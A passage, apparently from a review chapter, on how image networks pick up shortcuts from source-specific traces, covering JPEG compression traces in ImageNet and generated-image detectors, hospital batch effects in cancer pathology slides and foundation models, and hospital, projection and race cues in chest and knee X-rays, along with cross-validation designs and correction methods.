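The controlled experiment shows that a strong correlation can reduce accuracy, but the natural correlation in ImageNet is far below the levels at which accuracy clearly fell. An ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the most helpful and the most harmful arrangement of JPEG settings. Real collections are seldom arranged in either way, although a single unusual picture may be in a similar situation. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how much the traces affect practical tasks and the benchmarks that compare encoders.

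Natural correlations may not be the only cause. The researchers trained a network on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. Its features still revealed settings about as clearly as those of a network trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator may reproduce traces from its own training pictures. But training on detailed pictures may also make a network sensitive to fine detail, even when no trace predicts the class.

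Researchers disagree about how neural networks identify which web collection a photograph came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports 78.4 percent accuracy on pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4 percent at 32 by 32, and concludes that faint traces are not the main reason for the networks' success. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), passing the pictures through a network that compresses and reconstructs them lowered accuracy only from 82.0 to 77.4 percent. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) attributes the networks' success to signs of the pictures' resolution. The 2024 tests show that a network can do well on pictures with many of the traces removed, but a network trained on unaltered pictures may still rely on those traces. Some signs of the original resolution may also have survived the processing.

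### Removing the traces

Ramos and colleagues trained an image-text encoder with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. Its features revealed much less about software settings and somewhat less about cameras. Encoders trained without labels usually rely on such changes, which may explain why they are less sensitive to these traces. This can't be the whole explanation, because some image-text encoders trained without strong changes also reveal relatively little about compression.

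For finished encoders, Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer that transforms the features. They train it against a classifier that tries to identify the JPEG setting:

1. They train the classifier on the transformed features while keeping the new layer fixed.
2. They fix the classifier and adjust the layer to make the classifier's answers as uncertain as possible. The layer must also keep each picture's features close to the original ones and push apart pictures that share a setting.
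3. They repeat both steps ten times.

The table shows results for a network trained on the original ImageNet-1k pictures. "Interference" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the helpful and harmful arrangements.

| Treatment | JPEG setting identified | Resizing identified | Manufacturer identified | JPEG interference | Camera interference | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
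| Standard training | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Blur, colour changes and greyscale | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The adversarial method used only JPEG settings, yet it also reduced traces of resizing and cameras. All three affect fine detail. A network may therefore represent them in overlapping ways, so that suppressing one weakens the others. In earlier work on visible shortcuts, such as watermarks, suppressing one shortcut instead made networks rely more on others.

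With both treatments, the features still predicted the settings better than chance. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures but often improved on unusual ones. With blur, colour changes and greyscale during training, accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4 to 30.0 percent. Training on greyscale pictures might help with sketches anyway, so this gain may not come from removing the traces.

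### File formats in collections of generated images

Natural correlations are much stronger in many collections used to train detectors of AI-generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six of these collections. In every one, all or most of the real photographs were JPEG-compressed, while the generated images were stored as PNG, which preserves every pixel value. A detector can therefore score well by recognising compression.

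They trained a detector on GenImage, one of these collections, and found that it tended to classify generated pictures as real after JPEG compression. Compression might have caused this by destroying traces of the generator, so they also tested the detector on uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces. It classified 80.45 percent as real before compression, 94.84 percent after compression at quality 95, and 100 percent at quality 60.

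Picture size was another clue, because each generator produced pictures of a fixed size while the real photographs varied. The researchers retrained the detector on pictures with similar sizes and the same JPEG quality. Its average accuracy across eight generators rose from 71.68 to 82.74 percent, although the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. They also compressed the PNG test pictures to match, so part of the gain may come from that change. When the detector was trained on one generator's pictures and tested on another's of the same size, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, apparently because the shared size had inflated the earlier score.

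The bias can also distort robustness tests. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy compression seemed to improve one detector's performance on GenImage. The real photographs had already been compressed, so further compression initially degraded them less than the generated pictures. Saving all the images at the same quality changed this trend but not the ranking of generators by difficulty.

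Two classes of images can differ in compression even when they share a file format. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, evaluated detectors on 2,000 JPEG pictures of faces, half of them generated. In a check of 250 files from each class, all the real photographs shared one table of rounding steps and all the generated ones shared another. A program could separate these files by reading only the table, which is stored at the start of each file. One detector had ranked the faces almost perfectly, but the team could not tell how much of its success came from compression.

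Recompressing every picture at the same JPEG quality still leaves a difference between the real and generated ones, because the real ones have then been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated ones only once. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) avoids this problem in one test by using a collection in which both the real and generated pictures are uncompressed.

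Newer detectors differ widely in how much they depend on format. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 7,200 pictures, half real and half generated, and made four versions of each: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format) and a simulation of repeated sharing on social media. They tested every combination of one version for the real pictures and one for the generated ones, and measured how often a detector rated a generated picture higher than a real one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Swapping the versions between the two classes changed this figure by 5.7 to 35.7 percentage points on average for eight of ten trained detectors, but by only 0.6 points for the least affected. One detector's figure fell to 13.2 percent in its worst combination, meaning it usually rated real pictures as more likely to be generated.

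Sensitivity to fine traces may still help a network detect generated pictures, because generators leave such traces too. Stojnić and colleagues found that their networks were better at spotting generated pictures when compression had been strongly correlated with class during training. However, they followed the method of an earlier study whose collection, according to Grommelt and colleagues, held photographs as JPEGs and generated pictures as PNGs, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising JPEG compression.

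## Hospital signatures in cancer tissue slides

Compression settings in ImageNet are only weakly correlated with what a photograph shows, but the source of a medical image can reveal much more about its label, because hospitals specialise and treat different patients. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) examined 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that many researchers use to train and test cancer models. The slides came from 141 institutions, up to 57 of which had supplied only one type of cancer. A network that recognises a slide from one of these single-cancer institutions can identify the cancer type without using anything about the tumour.

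### From tissue to image file

A laboratory either freezes a tissue sample or preserves it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin wax. A technician cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains it with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide under magnification, and software usually compresses the image. The file can contain billions of pixels, so most programs cut it into small squares, called patches.

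Every step in preparing and digitising a slide can leave artifacts. Freezing and formalin change the tissue in different ways, and the colours depend on the stain's recipe and how long the slide is stained. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and image compression adds further artifacts. A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples caused by this processing rather than by biology.

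### Recognising the hospital

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a TCGA slide. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), averaged over all hospitals. For each hospital, the AUROC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen slide from that hospital higher than a randomly chosen slide from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

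The average was between 0.964 and 0.998 for each of six types of cancer. A pathologist had marked the tumour on every slide so that ink and similar marks would not affect the result. A network given only clinical characteristics, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, averaged 0.623.

Stain normalisation, the usual remedy for differences in staining, adjusts the colours of all slides to a common standard. It lowered the networks' AUROC only modestly, and the AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer with every method tested, including conversion to greyscale.

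One reason is that hospitals also differ in texture. Howard and colleagues measured texture by counting how often a pixel of brightness i lies next to one of brightness j. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of such pairs, the contrast of a picture is

Σ Pᵢⱼ (i − j)²,

which is zero for a uniform picture and large for one with many abrupt changes. On breast cancer slides, all the texture measures varied more between hospitals than any simple colour measure did, and normalisation hardly changed this.

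Pathologists can see that some hospitals' slides are bluer and others pinker, and they can recognize the typical damage from freezing. Small shifts in average texture, sensor noise and mild compression are much harder to see, though a network can detect them by combining evidence from many pixels. Howard and colleagues did not ask pathologists to identify each slide's hospital, so it is unclear how much of the signature pathologists would notice.

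A network's features can reveal which hospital a slide came from even if the network was not trained to recognise hospitals. Dehkharghanian and colleagues trained a small classifier on features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, and it identified the hospital with 70 percent accuracy among the 24 largest contributors. Accuracy rose to 86 percent with features from a network of the same design trained to distinguish cancer types in TCGA. They concluded that the second network had learned hospital patterns because these helped it to identify the cancers. Another possible reason for the higher accuracy is that training on tissue makes a network more sensitive to fine detail in slides generally.

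### A stain added to one hospital's slides

Howard and colleagues simulated a hospital signature to compare the effects of staining and biology. They used breast cancer slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh, to limit the influence of real differences between hospitals. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from a group of 69.

The 46 other slides all showed tumours with oestrogen receptors, a trait that networks can detect well in tissue. The researchers varied the share of target slides whose tumours lacked these receptors, to represent a difference between patients. They also varied the share with an artificial stain, which raised hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5 percent. If the increase was proportional, a pixel with a brightness of 200 on the 0 to 255 scale rose by at most 10, close to the customary limit of 8/255 in attack research.

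Without the stain, the network performed better as more of the target tumours lacked the receptors. As the researchers stained more of the target slides, this relationship broke down. Once all 23 target slides had the stain, the AUROC was 1.00, and no normalisation method reduced it below 0.934. Greyscale conversion lowered the AUROC most, but it removes only colour, not differences in brightness.

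These figures were similar to those for real hospitals, which Howard and colleagues took as evidence that networks recognise hospitals mainly by batch effects. The experiment does show that a slight colour shift is enough for recognition, but it is weaker evidence about real hospitals, whose patients differ in much more than one receptor.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Researchers often test a model by cross-validation, in which they divide the data into several parts, called folds, and use each fold once for testing and the other times for training. If they divide the slides at random, every large hospital appears in both the training and the test data. Preserved-site cross-validation prevents this:

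1. For each hospital, count the patients with and without the trait that the model should predict.
2. Assign each hospital as a whole to one of three folds, so that the folds contain similar numbers of patients with the trait, and similar numbers without it.
3. Train on two folds and test on the third.
4. Repeat until each fold has served as the test set, and average the results.

For the second step, let n_{s,f} be the number of patients at hospital s with trait value f, and let m_{s,c} be 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 otherwise. With k folds and N_f patients who have trait value f, a program minimises

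Σ over c and f of ( Σₛ m_{s,c} n_{s,f} − N_f / k )²,

while placing every hospital in exactly one fold. Suppose that six hospitals have supplied 240 patients, half of whom have a certain mutation:

| Hospital | With the mutation | Without it | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| E | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 15 | 35 | 3 |

Each fold then has 40 patients with the mutation and 40 without, so the sum is zero. Pairing A with E and B with F would give 1,700. With a random split, a model that recognises only the hospital and always gives that hospital's more common answer would be right for about 160 of the 240 patients, or 67 percent. With preserved-site folds, the test hospitals are absent from the training data, so what the model learned about the other hospitals would not help.

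Howard and colleagues compared the two methods on 58 traits, of which 56 seemed predictable with ordinary cross-validation. When they kept each hospital's slides together, the AUROC fell for 51 of the 56, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average fall over all 58 traits was 0.069, but some traits fell much more.

| Trait | Cancer | AUROC, ordinary folds | AUROC, preserved-site folds |
|---|---|---|---|
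| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mutation in the gene PIK3R1 | Squamous cell lung | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

AUROC changed little for most traits that pathologists can see in tissue, such as tumour grade, and for several mutations, including those in TP53 in breast cancer. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the model usually ranked patients in the wrong order. This can happen by chance when few patients have a mutation, or because an association learned at some hospitals is reversed at others.

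A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model used the hospital as a shortcut, because the model may have learned real tissue features but recognised them less reliably under an unfamiliar stain. One result supports this explanation for some traits. With preserved-site folds, 35.7 percent of predictable traits became undetectable without stain normalisation, compared with 17.5 percent after one type of normalisation.

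There is more direct evidence of a shortcut for ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. Models tested with ordinary folds wrongly assigned African ancestry to patches from its European patients more often than models tested with preserved-site folds, but the comparison included only three European patients.

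### Large pathology models

Many researchers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled slides whose features other programs can use. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 TCGA patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. For every patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated

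number with the same cancer type / number from the same centre.

Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had a ratio of 0.74, and a simple classifier using its features identified the centre with 99.3 percent accuracy and the cancer type with 83 percent.

The errors were also related to the centre. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. In the two cancer types supplied by all five centres, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the misclassified patch's own centre if centre made no difference, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest ones did.

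PathoROB, a benchmark published in 2026 by a team that included de Jong and Teuwen, extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

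PathoROB uses a different robustness index, on a scale from 0 to 1:

SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other hospitals, and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same hospital. If a set of tumour patches has 700 neighbours that are tumour patches from elsewhere and 300 that are normal patches from the same hospital, the index is 0.7. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, so none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher.

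An average index can hide individual patches on which a model is not robust. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026), Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens point out that the index leaves out every patch that has no SO or OS neighbours nearby. In a collection of lymph-node patches, only 10 to 46 percent counted towards it, depending on the model. Their measure searches further out until it finds neighbours of both types, then compares the distances. For all 20 models, some patches were at least as close to the wrong class from the same hospital as to the right class from another hospital. The share of such patches ranged from 9 percent for the best model to 99 percent for the worst, Hibou-L.

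Hibou-L nevertheless distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97 percent accuracy in the same collection. Most patches had close neighbours of the same class from the same hospital, so matching by hospital rarely conflicted with matching by class. This accuracy is therefore a poor guide to performance on slides from a hospital outside the collection. The hospital was slightly harder to identify with a network trained on ordinary photographs than with any of the 20 pathology models, consistent with the earlier comparison by Dehkharghanian and colleagues. However, that network was also the worst at recognising tumours.

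### From patches to whole slides

A diagnosis usually concerns a whole slide, so a program has to combine the features of many patches. This averages out random errors in single patches, but probably not the hospital's signature, because all the patches on a slide went through the same processing.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether hospital bias affects whole-slide results. They used six pathology models and four collections, each with slides from two hospitals. The correlation between hospital and diagnosis, measured by Cramér's V, ranged from 0 to 1 across the training sets and was always 0 in the test sets. Accuracy generally fell as the training correlation rose, so the bias does affect whole-slide results.

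The size of the effect depended on the model. The researchers averaged accuracy over all levels of correlation, on a scale where guessing gives 50. For two types of breast cancer, the best model scored above 90 and the weakest below 60. Two models trained on pictures with text did particularly well on this task. The collection contained only 39 slides of the rarer type, so some of the low scores may reflect a shortage of examples. In few real collections is the correlation between two hospitals and a diagnosis near 1, but small collections assembled from specialist centres can come close.

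### Different patients or different processing?

A network that recognises a hospital may be responding partly to real differences between tumours rather than to artifacts, because hospitals also differ in their patients. In TCGA's breast cancer collection, ancestry, receptor status and several other traits varied significantly between hospitals. At two hospitals, most patients' disease had progressed within three years. The clinical characteristics that Howard and colleagues tested explain little of the network's ability to recognise hospitals, but tumours may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

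Preserved-site cross-validation can make a real link between tissue and outcome look false if the link exists at only one hospital. The model never sees the same hospital in both training and testing, so it can't learn that link and then be tested on it.

Scanning the same tissue several times can separate the two explanations. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues studied 2,875 patients with bowel cancer. For each patient, they had one slide stained and scanned in the UK and another, from the same tumour, stained in Norway and scanned on five scanners. They used features from eight pathology models to predict whether each patient's outcome would be good or poor.

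Two images from the same patient received the same prediction about 80 percent of the time with Hibou-L, 86 percent with Phikon-v2 and 90 to 93 percent with the other six models. Differences between patients cannot explain the disagreements. The five Norwegian scans showed the same slice, so they also avoided the slight differences that may exist between neighbouring slices of one tumour. For every model, a linear classifier trained on another group of patients identified which of the five scanners had made an image with at least 98.6 percent accuracy.

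### Removing the signature

The simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average features from all its slides. This also removes real biological differences if the hospitals have different mixes of patients. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumours and 0 for normal tissue, and that 90 percent of hospital A's slides but only 10 percent of hospital B's show tumours. The averages are then 0.9 and 0.1. After subtraction, a tumour from A becomes 0.1 and normal tissue from B becomes −0.1, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2. If all of A's slides showed tumours and none of B's did, the difference would disappear.

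On slides of stomach tissue, however, this correction worked fairly well. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that it lowered the accuracy of hospital recognition from 91.0 to 70.9 percent, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the largest hospital. Stronger corrections lowered this accuracy to below 60 percent but did not improve classification of the tissue.

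Carretero and colleagues tested ComBat, a method from genetics that adjusts the average and spread of each hospital's features while trying to preserve biological differences. It lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups. The average loss was 0.63 points, but one model lost 8.5 points on the breast cancer task and another gained 7.8 points on the lymph-node collection.

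A model's features can also carry information about both the disease and the source of the slide. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides from nine patients at one hospital. HistoEncoder, the only one trained specifically on prostate tissue, was best at grading cancer on a slide left out of training, with 59.7 percent accuracy. Its features also revealed most clearly which slide a patch came from. Because each patient had only one slide, some of what identified the slide may have been real biological differences between patients.

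*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) presents a method that aims to keep only the biological information in a slide by putting it into words. The method uses a language model that can read images, with instructions to describe the cells and tissue structure but leave out stain colours and brightness. The descriptions may also omit biological details that are hard to put into words.

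Images of the same tissue under different conditions offer a more direct solution, because the differences between them come mostly from processing. Henriksen and colleagues added two penalties when training their prediction models. One made the features of the same spot similar across scanners and different from those of other patients. The other penalised differences between the final predictions for the same slide. Agreement between images of the same patient rose above 95 percent for six of the eight pathology models.

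Accuracy also improved in a second task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement from 83 to 97 percent. Weighting the penalties too heavily made the predictions still more consistent but less accurate. The best weight varied widely between models and tasks, so users would need separate data to choose it.

Other teams have changed the pathology models themselves. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, while its predecessor, Phikon, reached only 0.63. Average performance on other pathology tasks also rose slightly. The researchers did not publish their training method, so others cannot check it or apply it to other models.

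*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a complete fine-tuning method using tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. The model receives a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the same spot among 900 patches with another combination. Because all 900 share the same stain and scanner, the model can't use the signature to identify the right patch.

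This raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested by 0.05 to 0.37, and most ended near 0.9. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the team used the same benchmark to decide when to stop training. Performance on most other tasks improved, but several models became worse at estimating how certain their answers were. The training images came from a single set of tissue samples, so they could teach the models to ignore differences in stains and scanners, but not in how hospitals freeze or preserve tissue.

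## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

A network can recognise the source of a chest X-ray about as easily as that of a tissue slide, even though an X-ray needs no slicing or staining. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a network to identify the source, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

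Some of the cues were easy to see. Radiology technicians place a small metal marker beside the patient to show left or right, and these markers often differ between hospitals. But the network could apparently identify the hospital without them. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and an average of 35.7 regions per image indicated the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. In this type of network, the features for one region also contain information from the surrounding pixels, so a single marker may have influenced many regions. Zech and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in technique, image processing or compression also contributed.

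X-rays can also differ between departments of the same hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The emergency department used another manufacturer's scanners, and its stored images contained distinctive text and had inverted brightness, so air looked white. The researchers noticed these obvious differences only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent), so even a model for a single hospital could use the department as a shortcut.

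### How a hospital becomes a diagnosis

In the collected data, 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling software was also more liberal, counting cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A model that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image will therefore look accurate. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that come from the NIH. If we draw one image from each group, the ranking is right with probability ab. When both come from the same hospital, the model has to guess, so

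AUROC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b) / 2.

Here a is 0.915 and b is 0.799, which gives an AUROC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. If pneumonia were equally common at both hospitals, a + b would be 1 and the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

The table shows the AUROC of networks trained to detect pneumonia.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
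|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on images from that hospital but 0.717 on NIH images, and the network trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on NIH images but 0.695 on Mount Sinai images.

The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on their combined images, but only 0.733 at one hospital and 0.805 at the other when each was tested separately. Much of the higher figure therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. Pooling the data did not make the network worse in Indiana, where it scored highest of the three networks, but the combined test greatly overstated its accuracy. Keeping all of a hospital's images in one fold, as Howard and colleagues did with tissue slides, would avoid this problem.

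To isolate the effect of disease rates, the researchers drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent. The second column applies the formula above.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
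| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal pneumonia rates raised the model's score on images from the two training hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images, so the apparent decline there is uncertain, but the gap between the two tests is clear.

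### Hip fractures and scanners

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a fracture detector relied on such cues. The networks identified the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUROC of 1.00 and detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers then chose fracture-free test images that resembled the fracture images in other respects. After matching for age and sex, the AUROC for fractures was still 0.76. Also matching for weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding the scanner, department and other hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

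A stronger detector from another team scored 0.99 both before and after matching, although fewer variables were available for that test. Models therefore don't always depend on hospital cues, even strong ones. A network that can recognise the fracture itself probably benefits less from information about the scanner.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design. They took positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to the disease, predicted the label perfectly.

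The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better. The drop in performance also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" did not explain it.

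To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart. The researchers then edited images to check whether these areas mattered:

- They swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had a larger effect.
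- Shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

All of these cues were visible, but a radiologist would have had no reason to treat a letter in the corner of the image as a sign of infection.

### When the test hospital has the same artifact

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the external data. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' position occurred in both of their datasets, so it could have raised the external score too. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

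The direction of the X-ray beam is another cue that many hospitals share. The beam usually passes from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA) in patients who can stand. In patients who are immobile or critically ill, it often passes from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP), which makes the heart look larger. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) compared the two projections in 112,104 NIH images, adjusting for age and sex. The odds of a label for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, were 3.27 times as high in AP images as in PA images. The ratio was 1.90 for infiltration, 1.66 for fluid around the lungs and 1.19 for an enlarged heart.

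Sicker patients are more likely to have AP images, so the projection itself may not cause these differences. Yayan also did not train a diagnostic network, so the study shows that models could use projection as a shortcut but not that they do. A network that relies on projection will still look accurate at another hospital if that hospital also takes AP images of its sickest patients.

### Diet from a knee X-ray

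Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They deliberately chose traits that a knee X-ray should not reveal. The more than 25,000 images (Medical Economics, 2024) came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study. The networks did better than chance, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (Fraser, 2026) describes their accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

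Related work by the same team suggests how this is possible. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with more than 95 percent accuracy. The centres differed in their patients and outcomes, and if their patients' eating habits also differ, a network can use the centre to guess them. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, reports that removing known cues from equipment and sites barely helped. The networks could find other patterns, and Healthcare in Europe reports that they could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

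### Recorded race, a signal nobody has fully explained

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

Networks could still detect the signal in severely degraded images. They did well even after a filter had removed so much coarse structure that radiologists could not tell the image was an X-ray. Accuracy fell at low resolution but stayed above chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

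Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations for how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location still recognised race, so differences between hospitals cannot be the whole explanation. They could not isolate any image feature that accounted for the result.

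Later work points to how the X-rays were taken. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the acquisition settings to race recognition and to underdiagnosis, in which a model classifies a sick patient as healthy. Correcting for the settings reduced the underdiagnosis bias. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes view position as a major contributor to race recognition. This is compatible with the earlier results from single hospitals, because one scanner can take both AP and PA images. It is unclear how much of the signal would remain if every patient were X-rayed under identical conditions, and what it would consist of.

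The result also may not hold for every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound, but predicted race less accurately. Race prediction transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

### Information a network contains but may not use

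As with camera traces, a disease network's features can reveal race even if the network does not use those features for diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a new last layer trained to predict race can rely on features that the original last layer ignored.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore varied how much of this information a disease network contained. They added a second output that predicted race or age, and trained many versions of the network that either strengthened or suppressed the features useful for that prediction. If differences in error rates between groups grow with the amount of information, the network is probably using a shortcut. They found this pattern for race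 in a network that detects enlarged hearts, with a correlation of 0.469. In a skin model, errors in recognising acne varied with age, but not significantly with how much age information the model contained.

Recent disease models still contain some information about race. Sutariya and Petersen could predict race from such a model's features with an AUROC of 0.639 on images from the training source and 0.623 on an outside collection. Cropping the images to the lungs hardly affected diagnosis and lowered the AUROC for race to 0.593 on the outside collection, but did not change it on images from the training source. Blacking out everything except the lungs and their surroundings lowered the AUROC for race on the outside collection further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis there from 0.742 to 0.696.

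### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Researchers can now use image generators to change one finding in an X-ray and leave most of the rest alone. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used one to add diseases to real X-rays with no abnormal findings. Two radiologists judged 93 percent of the edited images realistic. For the six findings used in the main tests, the requested change appeared in 89 to 99 percent of cases.

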